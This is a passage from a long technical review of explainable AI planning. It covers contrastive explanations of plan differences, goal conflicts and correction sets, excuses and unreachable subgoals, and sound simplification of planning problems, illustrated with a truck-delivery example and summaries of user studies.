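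Krarup and colleagues expected people to name a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did. The other 80 named two to five. The truck example shows why someone might want more than one cause. The meat spoils only through the combination of T1's lack of refrigeration, the 21-minute limit and the 25-minute drive past the grocer. One participant explained that the meat would spoil after 21 minutes, so the truck had to go to the butcher first, which was the longer way. A search for the smallest set of details would return only the spoiling limit, and the reader would have to work out the rest.

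The study also gives a reason to want more than a comparison of two plans. Of the information whose origin the researchers could identify, 80.7% came from outside the plans, such as from the task description or the participant's own reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

But people's explanations are not always worth copying. Removing the detail they cited made no difference in 48 cases, and 27 of those came from one question about the satellite. Although they had the whole task in front of them, many participants wrongly blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite can do this while it is busy with something else, so it adds no time.

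The study shows how people explain a difference between plans, but not which explanations help others understand it, because nobody had to read the 160 explanations and then judge a plan. For T3, participants cited the bridge's weight limit most often, with 16 mentions, compared with ten each for the missing refrigeration and the spoiling limit. These counts don't show whether a dispatcher would learn more from being told about the bridge or about the meat. That may depend on which of the two he has overlooked.

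### A faster search for causes like these

In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) use the study's results to narrow the search. Their program looks for causes that account for the whole difference and change the original plan as little as possible. Three rules let it skip most combinations.

The simplest rule is to ignore the order in which the program removes details. Removing the spoiling limit and then the weight limit gives the same problem as removing them in the reverse order, so with 21 details the program has 210 pairs to test instead of 420.

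Another rule relies on the fact that removing details can never make the best plan worse. Once the drive between the shops takes no time, the best round takes ten minutes. Further removals might shorten it but can't lengthen it, so perturbation can't fall below 0.6. The program therefore stops extending that combination. In T3's case, the program keeps trying further removals after removing the weight limit, because the best round still takes 25 minutes and T3's takes 35. Removing another detail as well might eliminate that difference without disturbing the original plan.

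The program also skips any combination that contains a smaller one that already works. If the spoiling limit explains the difference on its own, the program doesn't test it together with the weight limit. This rule should save a lot of testing in problems like the delivery, where 489 of 585 combinations worked. It also favors the smallest explanation, although more than half of the participants' explanations named several details.

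Removing a detail can count as perturbation even when the detail is irrelevant to the question. Suppose every truck needs a five-minute safety check before it leaves. With the check, T2's round takes 30 minutes and T1's takes 40. Without it, they take 25 and 35. The difference is unchanged, so convergence is 0, but perturbation is 5/30, or about 0.17. Krarup and colleagues suggest separating this kind of simplification from real damage to the problem. They also tried removing such details throughout the search to make planning easier, but the results were not promising.

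The program uses rules to determine what it can skip and a heuristic to choose what to try first. Krarup and colleagues compared three heuristics with a search that used none. The first prioritises removals that bring the costs of the two plans closest together. The second prioritises those that change the cost of the original plan least. The third counts how many actions the original plan and its simplified version don't share, and prioritises removals with the smallest count. They ran the tests on standard planning problems about space station crews, lifts, rovers and stacking crates.

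| Search order | First full cause | First full cause with no perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| No heuristic | 323 s | 429 s |
| Smallest difference between the two plans | 232 s | 339 s |
| Smallest change in cost to the original plan | 252 s | 356 s |
| Fewest changed actions in the original plan | 218 s | 327 s |

Counting changed actions cut the average time to find the first full cause by about a third, and the time to find one with no perturbation by about a quarter. These gains come from the heuristic alone, because the search without a heuristic also used the new rules. The paper doesn't report how much time the rules save. The heuristic based on the difference between the two plans was slightly slower but found more causes, an average of eight per problem compared with six.

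A dispatcher with a truck waiting would find 218 seconds a long time. The program spends most of that time planning, because it has to solve two planning problems for every combination it tests. Testing the combinations in a better order only reduces how many it has to test.

The test problems also differed from a dispatcher's questions. Krarup and colleagues added conditions at random, and these often made a problem unsolvable unless several details were removed together. One condition, for example, required hoists to work from places where they weren't. They also haven't yet tested whether people find the explanations satisfying. The program outputs a list of removed details, and someone still has to turn "remove the event that spoils the meat at minute 21" into a sentence that tells the dispatcher why T1 can't go to the grocer first.

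## Why can the plan not do everything I asked for?

A dispatcher may have a list of wishes that the plan doesn't fully meet, but no particular round in mind. If the planner works out one alternative for him, he can see what he would give up by choosing it, but not whether another would suit him better. He needs to know which of his wishes can't be met together.

Suppose T1 is the only truck available, the depot has no cold store, and the dispatcher wants four things:

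- A: The cereals reach the grocer within 30 minutes.
- B: The meat reaches the butcher fresh.
- C: T1 picks up the grocer's empty crates.
- D: T1 finishes at the depot within 40 minutes.

T1 has to drive straight over the bridge to keep the meat fresh. It reaches the butcher after 20 minutes and the grocer after 35, which is too late for A. The drive from the grocer to the depot takes another ten minutes, so T1 finishes after 45 minutes and also can't both collect the crates and meet the 40-minute limit.

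### Conflicts and corrections

A goal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The dispatcher's list contains two conflicts, {A, B} and {B, C, D}. No plan achieves {A, B, C} either, but that set isn't a conflict, because A and B can't be achieved together even without C.

A correction set is a set of goals that the dispatcher can drop to make all the others achievable, with no goal in it that he could have kept. The correction sets here are {B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. He can give up the fresh meat, or the early cereals and either the crates or the time limit. {A, C} counts even though {B} is shorter, because dropping only A or only C would not be enough.

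Fouilhé and colleagues use a theorem that links the two. In their notation, MUS stands for the conflicts (minimal unsolvable subsets) and MCS for the correction sets:

MCS(G) = HIT(MUS(G))

HIT stands for the minimal hitting sets, which contain at least one goal from every conflict and no unnecessary goals. The theorem holds because a plan that achieves several goals also achieves any subset of them, so a list of goals is achievable unless it contains a conflict. The remaining goals are therefore achievable exactly when at least one goal from every conflict has been dropped. B belongs to both conflicts, so dropping B is enough. A dispatcher who insists on B has to drop A to resolve the first conflict, and C or D to resolve the second.

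In Fouilhé and colleagues' example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match are both in the evening, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}, and the correction sets are {cooking} and {match}. Shopping is in neither correction set because it conflicts with nothing.

### What all the alternatives have in common

In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (2020), Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed using conflicts to answer "why not?" questions. A single alternative plan may differ from the original in unrelated ways, so their answer describes what all plans that do what the person asked have in common.

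They call any yes-or-no feature of a plan a plan property, such as "the meat arrives fresh" or "the plan uses less than 100 units of energy". If X and Y are two sets of goals and Π is the set of all plans within the budget, they look for relations of the form

Π ⊨ ⋀(g∈X) g ⇒ ¬⋀(g∈Y) g

This means that every plan in Π that achieves all of X misses at least one goal in Y. The relation holds exactly when no plan achieves all the goals in X and Y, so the program only has to find the conflicts and can then split each one to fit the question. For example, a dispatcher who asks about fresh meat can learn from the conflict {B, C, D} that every plan achieving that goal misses the crates or the time limit. If he asks about the crates and the time limit instead, he learns that no plan achieving both also achieves the fresh meat goal.

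The answer depends on what resources the plans may use. In one example, a truck has three parcels to deliver and 13 units of fuel, so delivering the first parcel means giving up one of the other two. With 16 units, delivering the first parcel no longer requires giving up another.

### How a program finds the conflicts

The method that Eifler and colleagues call systematic weakening starts with all the goals and removes them one at a time. For the dispatcher's list, it works like this:

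1. The planner tries all four goals and finds that no plan achieves them.
2. It tries every set of three. {A, C, D} is achievable, since T1 can drive to the grocer and back in 20 minutes. The other three sets are not.
3. The program removes another goal from each of those three. Of the pairs, only {A, B} is unachievable.
4. A and B are each achievable alone.

The conflicts are the sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together but become achievable if the program removes any one goal. Here, they are {A, B} and {B, C, D}. The program can also start with no goals and add them one at a time, which works better when even small sets of goals cannot be achieved together.

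Both methods may have to call the planner for nearly every combination of goals. Four goals form 15 combinations, and 19 goals form 524,287. If the person asks about one goal, the program can require that goal and search only among the rest, which reduces the work.

These planner calls all explore the same situations and differ only in the goals they check. The methods Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues introduced in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* remove much of this duplication by exploring the situations once and recording which goals can be achieved together. With a budget of three quarters of the lowest known cost, the best method found all the conflicts in 745 of 1,517 test problems, just under half, compared with 522 for the older approach.

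### More conflicts than anyone can read

The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Suppose a driver has time for any five of ten customers but not six. Every group of six customers is then a conflict, which makes 210 conflicts, and every group of five is a correction set, which makes 252 correction sets. With 19 customers and time for nine, there would be 92,378 conflicts.

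In the first set of tests by Eifler and colleagues, many types of problem had fewer than ten conflicts on average, but one problem had 3,060. That list is too long for people to read, so the program has to select from it or summarise it.

A single conflict proves that the dispatcher can't have everything, but others may remain after he resolves it. Dropping the goals in one correction set is enough to get him a plan, though the set may include the goal he cares about most. The program can choose a better set if he enters his preferences. It could also offer the set with the fewest goals, but here he would lose the fresh meat.

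Sometimes one sentence can replace the whole list of conflicts. In a card game with four suits, Eifler and colleagues found that every group of three suits was a conflict. They suggested the summary "It is only possible to finish two card suits", but left finding such patterns automatically to later work. "Any five customers, but not six" would likewise replace all 210 conflicts.

Even short lists of conflicts are easy to misread. For four lift passengers, the paper lists the conflicts {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, then explains that transporting passenger 4 would leave nobody else with a ride. That is true of passenger 3, who conflicts with each of the others, but passenger 4 can travel with either passenger 1 or passenger 2.

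### Wishes about the course of a plan

A goal usually concerns how things stand at the end. "Never take the children shopping" concerns every moment of the plan, and "visit the butcher before the grocer" concerns the order of events. Eifler and colleagues express such wishes in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "until". Fouilhé and colleagues write the first wish, for one child, as

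□¬at(kid, store)

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". To require that a truck loads parcel 1 before parcel 2, one can write ¬in(p2, truck) U in(p1, truck), meaning that parcel 2 stays out of the truck until parcel 1 is in it.

The program turns each formula into a small monitor that follows the plan step by step, and adds a fact to the problem that is true at the end only if the plan satisfies the wish. This extends the trick that Cashmore and colleagues use to forbid an action. The wish is then an ordinary goal, and the program can look for conflicts as before.

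In one example, a user asks why truck T1 doesn't take a certain road. If it did, either the other truck would have to use a road the user wants it to avoid, or two parcels could no longer travel in the same truck. None of these wishes is about where the parcels end up.

Most people can't write such formulas, so Fouilhé and colleagues have a language model translate users' wishes from everyday language. If the model mistranslated a wish, the system would report conflicts that follow from the formula but not necessarily from what the user asked for. They suggest translating the formula back into plain words so that the user can check it.

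### Six questions and where their answers come from

Fouilhé and colleagues use the same two lists to answer all six of their question types. Suppose the planner proposes the 20-minute trip to the grocer and back, which meets A, C and D, and the dispatcher asks about fresh meat (B). The last two questions arise if he demands all four things from the start.

| Question | Computed from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
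| Why isn't the meat fresh? | conflicts | It clashes with the early cereals, and with the crates and the time limit taken together. |
| What if I insist on it? | conflicts | You lose the early cereals, and either the crates or the time limit. |
| Can I have it as well? | conflicts | No. |
| How can I get it? | correction sets | Give up the early cereals, and also the crates or the time limit. |
| Why is there no plan? | conflicts | A clashes with B, and B with C and D together. |
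| How can I make a plan possible? | correction sets | Give up B, or A and C, or A and D. |

For the first three questions, the program takes the conflicts that consist of B and goals the current plan meets, and removes B from each:

{A, B} \ {B} = {A} and {B, C, D} \ {B} = {C, D}

To answer "How can I get it?", it takes the correction sets that don't contain B and removes any goals that the plan fails to meet anyway.

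The answer to "Can I have it as well?" is "no", although the dispatcher could have fresh meat if he gave up other things. Fouilhé and colleagues interpreted the question this way because the human planners who supplied sample answers never considered giving up a goal that the plan already met. Their template for the second answer tells the user that he could no longer satisfy "any of the goal sets", so a dispatcher who reads this about {C, D} might think he has to give up both.

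### Do these answers help people choose?

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues compared people who could ask about conflicts with people who couldn't. They used three tasks: delivering parcels with limited fuel, organising a family's afternoon and scheduling a Mars rover. Each task had 13 to 15 wishes, worth different numbers of points, and between 25 and 102 conflicts. One hundred people worked on each task for up to half an hour, half of them with explanations. They chose which wishes to enforce, saw whether a plan existed and tried again. High scores earned a bonus.

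People with explanations scored significantly higher throughout the family task and from about the 15th minute of the parcel task. In the rover task, they were slightly ahead at first, but people without explanations caught up, and the difference was never significant. Participants who had already used the tool for another task did better with the rover, so some of the difficulty may have come from learning the tool.

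The comparison is probably biased somewhat in favour of the explanations. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked for one. They couldn't exclude similarly passive people from the other group, because nobody in that group could ask for explanations.

People without explanations also described what they would have liked to know. In 16% of the answers, they wanted to know how the wishes depended on each other, which the other group could ask about. In 14%, they asked about the rules, such as whether one truck could leave a parcel for another to pick up. A list of conflicts wouldn't have closed that model gap.

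Fouilhé and colleagues' 2026 study used a harder version of the family task, called Parents' Afternoon. A parent and two children, Alice and Bob, have 19 possible activities between 8:00 and 18:00, such as homework, basketball, a piano lesson and mowing the grass. They share one car, which only the parent can drive. Each activity is worth one to three points, and the list contains 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets.

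The best selection scores 27 of the 37 points. It leaves out six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, even though no activity is worth more than its three points. Choosing the most valuable activities first, a common strategy in the 2022 study, would therefore lead people away from the best selection.

The 131 participants, recruited online, had 15 minutes and could earn a bonus. One group used the interface with suggested questions, in which a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) also phrased the answers. The other group used the menu and got answers from fixed templates. For both groups, a conventional program computed the conflicts and correction sets beforehand, because computing them during the session would have taken too long. The language model was not given the number of points each activity was worth, so it couldn't recommend the best selection.

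| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached 27 points | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 min | 14.0 min |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores did not differ significantly. The language-model group seemed to reach good scores in fewer attempts, but this difference was not significant either. They asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several requests to the program that looked up the conflicts. For example, "Can I enforce any other goals?" triggered one request for each activity not yet included. Their questions produced 41.7 requests on average.

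Users of the language-model interface gave higher average ratings on every questionnaire item. The difference was significant for two items, which asked whether the explanations had helped them improve their plans and whether they had made the task easier. However, the interface didn't measurably improve their plans.

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but in the template group they did not. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations helped those who used them most. But people who try harder may both ask more and score higher, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether either interface was better than none, because everyone had explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues rely on the 2022 study for that.

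The researchers checked a sample of 100 questions, and most of the translation errors they found were about where to send a question. The language model asked for unnecessary clarification, or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without consulting the conflicts. The study provides no evidence about the translation of new wishes, because the researchers had switched that step off so that everyone would solve the same task.

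They also didn't check whether the language model's summaries were correct. With 224 conflicts, the model often has to choose which ones to mention and how to combine them. A participant would have found it hard to notice an error in a summary, because it was meant to save them from reading the full list.

### When the person asks why there is no plan

Knowing which goals conflict doesn't explain why they conflict. A dispatcher who hears that he can't have both fresh meat and early cereals may still not see that T1 needs 20 + 15 = 35 minutes to reach the grocer. Eifler and colleagues listed explaining why goals conflict as an open problem in both 2020 and 2022. Two other kinds of answer use the planning problem itself, not just the list of wishes.

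An excuse, a concept Göbelbecker and colleagues introduced in 2010, is a smallest change to the problem that would make it solvable. For T3, one such change is lifting the bridge's weight limit. The dispatcher's four wishes could all be met if the drive between the butcher and the grocer took 10 minutes instead of 15. T1 would then reach the grocer after exactly 30 minutes and the depot after 40, with the meat delivered fresh and the crates on board.

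That excuse is correct, but the dispatcher can't shorten the road. He could start T1's next job five minutes later and ask the grocer to wait five minutes longer. These are two changes instead of one, but he can make both by phone. To give excuses that people can act on, the program therefore needs information about which changes they can make.

The other kind of answer points to the first necessary step that the planner can't reach. In *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019), Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a woman who orders a taxi for herself and three friends and learns that she needs two. Any plan with one taxi would at some point put three passengers in the taxi, and a new city rule allows only two. They argue that in a complex problem an excuse may not be enough for someone to understand the failure, and that existing proofs that a problem has no solution are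 meant for programs to check.

Finding that step takes a detour. An unsolvable problem has no plans, so a program can't look for the steps that all its plans share. The method therefore uses simplified versions of the problem:

1. The program finds the simplest version that is still unsolvable.
2. It removes one more detail, so that the problem becomes solvable, and lists the subgoals that every plan for this easier version has to reach, in order.
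3. It puts the detail back and tests the subgoals one after another. The first one that the planner can't reach is the explanation, together with the details that make it unreachable.

In the main example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, and an operator on the ground doesn't know that part of the terrain is too rough to cross. If the simplified problem ignores the terrain, the rover can collect both samples, and every plan takes it to the rock. When the terrain is included, the rover can't reach the rock. The operator learns this and which paths are closed.

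An explanation of this kind for the dispatcher might be: "To keep the meat fresh, T1 has to go to the butcher first, which takes 20 minutes. The drive from there to the grocer takes another 15, so T1 can't arrive by minute 30." Unlike the conflict {A, B}, this includes the reason, and he can check it by adding two numbers.

Sreedharan and colleagues asked people to choose between explanations in a scripted conversation about a delivery. Of 39 people, 37 preferred an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, whether or not it also included one failed plan, to one that listed three failed plans. In a second group of about 60, three quarters wanted the subgoal included, and many of them also wanted to see a plan fail. Participants chose the explanation they liked best, so the study doesn't show which they would have understood best. Computing an explanation took eight seconds on average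 for the easiest type of problem and 34 minutes for the hardest.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* applies a similar idea to machines that move continuously. It looks for waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through and tests which ones the machine can reach. The thesis also uses a counterpart of goal conflicts, a minimal set of constraints on a route that can't all hold at once. These constraints describe the machine and its surroundings instead of the user's wishes, so they can show why a route fails.

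Correction sets and excuses are more useful to someone who wants to act, because each one leads to a plan if the person can accept the loss or make the change. The unreachable subgoal helps more with understanding the failure, but it shows only the first obstacle. Even if the dispatcher persuades the grocer to wait until minute 35, T1 still can't bring the crates back to the depot by minute 40.

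## How far can the problem be simplified before the explanation misleads?

The explanation of why T1 can't deliver both fresh meat and early cereals leaves out the crates, the 40-minute limit and the other trucks, so the dispatcher can check it quickly. But he may conclude that these details don't matter, and then be surprised when T1 gets back to the depot late. Sreedharan and colleagues' 2025 method also relies on leaving things out, but it sets a condition on what a program may remove.

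### A robot that can't bake a cake

Their example is a robot chef. Its owner asks for a cake, the robot replies that it can't bake one, and the owner asks why. The robot's planner found no solution to a problem that includes every constraint on the robot's movements and every slip it might make. The owner could never check all that, so a program simplifies the problem and makes sure that the cake is still impossible:

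1. It drops the constraints on how the robot moves.
2. It drops randomness, so that every action turns out as well as it possibly can.
3. It replaces the goal with an earlier one. Every cake needs batter, so if the robot can't make batter, it can't bake a cake.
4. It drops actions that are out of reach, such as using an industrial mixer in a cake factory.

The simplified problem contains little except mixing, which requires a whisk. As evidence, the program traces one attempt to make the cake, which fails at mixing because there is no whisk. The owner gets the claim that there is no way to bake the cake, along with the simplified problem and the failed attempt.

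The program can't also drop the whisk. If mixing didn't require one, the robot could make batter, and the small problem would no longer show that the cake is impossible. Among the problems in which the claim still holds, the method looks for the one that takes the person the least effort to check.

### Which claims carry over to the real problem

Sreedharan and colleagues call a transformation f sound for a criterion κ if

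f(M) ⊨ κ ⇒ M ⊨ κ

If the claim κ holds in the simplified problem f(M), it also holds in the real problem M. But a claim that holds in the real problem may fail in the simplified one, in which case the program has removed too much and has to restore some of what it removed.

This condition is too weak by itself. A reliable planner only tries to explain true claims, and if κ is true in M, the implication holds whatever f does. Suppose the dispatcher asks "why not T1?" and the claim is that no plan with T1 takes less than 25 minutes. A program could delete the bridge from the problem. T1 would then have to drive past the grocer, the meat would spoil, and T1 would have no plan at all. The claim holds in this simplified problem and takes seconds to check. But the dispatcher would believe that T1 can't make the delivery, and he would leave it parked when T2 is in the workshop.

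Sreedharan and colleagues therefore require transformations to be universally sound, meaning that the implication must hold for every criterion, not just the one in question. Deleting the bridge fails this test because "T1 has no chance of delivering" is true without the bridge and false with it.

A universally sound simplification can err only by being too optimistic. If the best plan took 30 minutes in the simplified problem and 25 in the real one, the claim "no plan takes less than 30 minutes" would be true in the first and false in the second. So simplifying may lower the cost of the best plan but never raise it, and may raise the chance of success but never lower it. Removing the 21-minute spoiling limit, for example, has these effects:

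| Claim | Without the spoiling limit | In the real problem |
|---|---|---|
| No plan with T1 takes less than 25 minutes. | true | true |
| No plan with T1 takes less than 35 minutes. | false | true |
| T1 has a 25-minute plan. | true | false |
| T3 has a plan. | true | false |

If something can't be done in the simplified problem, it can't be done in the real one, but something that can be done in the simplified problem may still be impossible in the real one. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contains a similar result for tasks with a logical layer and a physical one. A task that the logical layer alone makes infeasible is infeasible in practice, but a logically feasible task may still fail for physical reasons.

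Sreedharan and colleagues say that their condition keeps people from placing unwarranted trust in the system. It does keep them from accepting a false claim that something is impossible, but they may still expect too much. For example, the robot's owner may buy a whisk and expect a cake, because the simplified problem has no other obstacle to making batter. In the real problem, mixing produces no batter one time in four, and the robot may not be able to grip the whisk.

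### What a program can remove

The paper describes four classes of transformation and gives one technique for each. The last column uses the three claims from the paper's classification of questions: a minimum cost, no chance of success, and a limited chance of success.

| Transformation | What it removes | Time to compute | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| State abstraction | chosen facts, wherever they occur | polynomial | all three |
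| Determinization | randomness | one pass through the description | minimum cost, no chance |
| Decomposition | everything after a necessary subgoal | constant, once the subgoal is known | all three |
| Local approximation | actions and facts that are out of reach | polynomial | all three |

Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length, so these steps stay feasible for large problems.

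State abstraction deletes a fact from the starting state, the goal and every action. This avoids the depot gate problem, where the program deleted an effect but kept the precondition that relied on it. If two outcomes of an action become identical, the program merges them, adds their probabilities and keeps the lower cost. Both choices err on the optimistic side, as soundness requires. For example, the robot's mixing produces batter half the time, batter with bubbles a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. If the program deletes the fact about bubbles, mixing produces batter three quarters of the time.

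Determinization turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action that always works, and lets the planner choose among them. This amounts to assuming perfect luck, so anything impossible in the simplified problem is also impossible in the original. The simplified problem also gives a lower bound on cost, because a policy's lowest-cost successful run can't cost more than the policy does on average. It can't be used to show that the chance of success is limited to, say, 90%, but Sreedharan and colleagues still count determinization as universally sound because it never makes such a claim look true when it is false.

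Decomposition replaces the goal with a landmark, a fact that every successful plan has to make true at some point. For T1's round, "the meat is at the butcher" is a landmark, and reaching it takes at least 20 minutes. That explains why T1 can't finish in 15 minutes but not why it can't finish in 22, so for the second question the program has to keep the whole goal.

The chance of reaching a landmark can't be lower than the chance of reaching the goal, since every run that reaches the goal passes the landmark first. This inequality is reversed in the paper's formal definition and the lemma built on it, but correct in the proof. A program written from the definition could therefore accept a subgoal that is harder to reach than the goal, which could make a cake look impossible when it can be made.

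Swapping one goal for another takes no time, but finding a landmark is in general as hard as planning. Programs therefore search only for kinds of landmark that can be found in polynomial time. They can also search in the determinized problem, where planning is easier. For whole states, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) proves that a state every solution must pass through is the same kind of bottleneck before and after determinization.

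Local approximation keeps only the part of the problem that bears on the question. The paper's technique assumes that every action has its best outcome and never makes a fact false. It then lists the facts the robot could make true in one step, in two steps and so on. The program deletes anything that never appears on this list. The robot is in a house and can't get to a cake factory, so the program deletes the factory's industrial mixer.

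The program must keep extending this list until nothing new appears. In a later proof, Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as stopping once the goal appears, which would make the technique unsound. Suppose a hotel is 60 minutes from the depot by a direct road, but only 30 minutes by way of the station. After one step, the list contains both the hotel and the station. If the program stops there, it deletes the drive from the station to the hotel, which would have been the second step. The fastest route in the simplified problem then takes 60 minutes, even though the real problem has a 30-minute route.

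All four techniques simplify an existing description mostly by deleting parts of it. People also simplify by grouping things, as when a dispatcher thinks of driving, parking and unloading as one "delivery". *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) points out that existing theory states when such a grouping is sound or complete but not how to find one. The paper tests whether a language model can write the grouped version and uses a planner to help detect errors in it.

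### The simplest problem can hide the reason

Trying every sequence of transformations would take far too long, because the number of sequences grows exponentially and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore use a "stratified search", which deals with state abstraction first because removing one yes-or-no fact halves the number of possible states.

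The program starts with a problem that contains only the facts in the goal. If the claim fails, the program puts facts back, one at a time and in different combinations, until the claim holds. Among the versions with the fewest facts, it picks the one with the lowest estimated effort. It then tries determinization, decomposition and local approximation in that order, and keeps each change only if the claim still holds. Decomposition comes before local approximation because a nearer goal lets the program delete more.

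For the claim that no plan with T1 takes less than 25 minutes, the search would go like this:

1. With only the goal facts, T1 can unload the meat at the butcher without driving there. The round takes no time, so the claim fails.
2. The program puts back the facts that record whether T1 is at each shop. Now T1 has to visit both, which takes at least 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, and the claim holds.
3. The search needs no more facts. The spoiling limit and the refrigeration stay out.

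Every step of the explanation is sound, but it would still mislead the dispatcher. If the program shows the best round in this simplified problem as a witness, T1 drives to the grocer and then to the butcher in 25 minutes. That is the round he already had in mind, and it spoils the meat. He asked why the planner preferred T2, but the explanation suggests that T1 would do equally well.

The trouble arises because the threshold is only T2's 25 minutes. If the program had to preserve the stronger claim that no plan with T1 takes less than 35 minutes, it would have to restore the spoiling limit. Finding the strongest true claim requires finding the fastest plan with T1, which takes more computing but no more effort from the dispatcher.

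Another safeguard is to mark where the simplified problem leaves something out. *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a method that does this automatically. When it deletes a precondition, it makes the action's effects uncertain. T1 "may or may not" be able to unload the meat after driving past the grocer, so the dispatcher would at least know that the round could fail. Under the 2025 method, the action still looks reliable, although Sreedharan and colleagues require the system to tell people that the problem has been simplified and, where possible, how it differs from the real one.

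### What people read into a simple explanation

A general warning that an explanation is simplified may not be enough. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people accurate explanations of two simple prediction programs, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Participants judged one statement about what the explanation conveyed and another about something it left open.

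People most easily understood a ranking of the inputs by importance and a picture of where the program's decision changes. These were also the explanations they most often read too much into. Those who misread them were overconfident, while those who recognised the limits were less confident. The study was about predictions rather than plans, but the dispatcher would make the same mistake with T1's 25 minutes. A specific warning would probably help him more, such as "this leaves out that the meat spoils, so it doesn't show that T1 can do the round in 25 minutes".

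Simplifying too much can also make an explanation harder to use. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 17 people received up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender combined 100 decision trees, each of which checked several features of a song, but one group's explanations described a simpler model that checked only one feature. Participants found explanations this inaccurate more demanding and lost trust in them.

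The group given the most accurate and detailed explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best. The study had 17 people in four groups, so the result is only suggestive. The task also favoured detail, because participants had to describe how the whole recommender worked, whereas the dispatcher wants the answer to one question.

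### Did the simplified problems help?

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their transformations on 180 people recruited online, in six groups of 30. Participants read a conversation in which a system estimates how long a trip to the airport will take and a user asks why it can't be done in an hour. A taxi to the downtown station takes only 15 minutes, but it uses up the voucher the traveller needs for the shuttle to the terminal. Walking to the city station and taking the express train saves the voucher, but the whole trip then takes 15 + 25 + 50 + 15 = 105 minutes, even with luck.

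The full problem has 11 actions, four of them with uncertain outcomes, and 12 facts. The simplified version kept six facts, which reduced the possible combinations from 4,096 to 64. It also replaced boarding the flight with reaching the terminal. One group read the version with all four transformations, four groups each read a version with one transformation missing, and a sixth group read the full problem. Every version included one traced trip.

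Participants then had to say how the traveller could speed up the trip. Two of the five options were right, and choosing at least one of them counted as correct. Participants had 15 minutes, and in each group the two fastest people who got everything right earned a bonus. The researchers excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed a question that checked whether they had read the instructions.

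| Version | Correct, out of those included | Average time of those who were correct | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four transformations | 22 of 27 | 238 s | 85% |
| Without determinization | 23 of 27 | 281 s | 81% |
| Without local approximation | 24 of 27 | 370 s | 81% |
| Without decomposition | 17 of 24 | 249 s | 67% |
| Without state abstraction | 20 of 24 | 300 s | 67% |
| Full problem | 18 of 21 | 394 s | 90% |

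People who answered correctly took about 40% less time with all four transformations than with the full problem (p = 0.0004). Local approximation seems to have contributed most, since leaving it out added more than two minutes (p = 0.002). Leaving out state abstraction added about a minute, but the evidence for this is weak because the study made five comparisons and the p-value was 0.029. Leaving out either of the other two transformations made no significant difference to the time.

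Simplifying the problem did not clearly improve accuracy. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that 18 people answered correctly with the full problem, compared with 22 with the simplified one. But more people had been excluded from the full-problem group, and among those who remained, 86% were correct with the full problem and 81% with the simplified one. The full problem may have caused some of those exclusions, if its length made people run out of time, so neither the counts nor the percentages establish whether simplifying helped.

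The group without decomposition had the lowest accuracy, 71%. They had to follow the trip all the way to the plane, and Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that reasoning over more steps led them to wrong conclusions. Satisfaction was highest with the full problem, perhaps because its length impressed people, and the researchers take this as a reason not to judge explanations by how satisfied people are.

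The study doesn't show whether the simplified versions misled anyone. In the full problem, the traveller gets the express train only half the time, but once a program has removed chance, the traveller can choose it. Participants didn't have to say how likely the trip was to go as described, so a person who wrongly counted on the express could still have answered correctly.

In a second test, Sreedharan and colleagues ran the stratified search on 63 standard problems from seven planning domains and measured how long a solver needed before and after simplification. In six of the domains, the simplified problems were faster to solve, sometimes much faster. On problems about flying passengers between cities, the average solving time fell from 534 seconds to just over one second. But finding those simplified problems took more than three hours on average, over 20 times as long as solving the originals.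 On problems about lifts, the search took ten seconds, while solving the originals took 58.

The questions about cost were also easy. They only asked why a task couldn't be done in fewer than five actions, however long the real solution was. A program can simplify a long task a great deal before four actions are enough to complete it, so these results probably overstate how far a problem can be simplified when the alternative is nearly as short as the plan.

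### When nobody knows how much the person knows

The right amount of detail depends on who is asking, and the system often lacks that information. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes how to estimate that amount from the alternative plan the person suggests.

In the paper's example, a Mars rover returns to its base to recharge before it drives to a rock and takes a sample. One operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. She can't be taking the battery into account, so the rover answers that sampling requires a charge above 75%. An engineer asks why it doesn't charge from its solar panels on the way. He evidently knows about the battery, so the rover tells him that the panels aren't activated.

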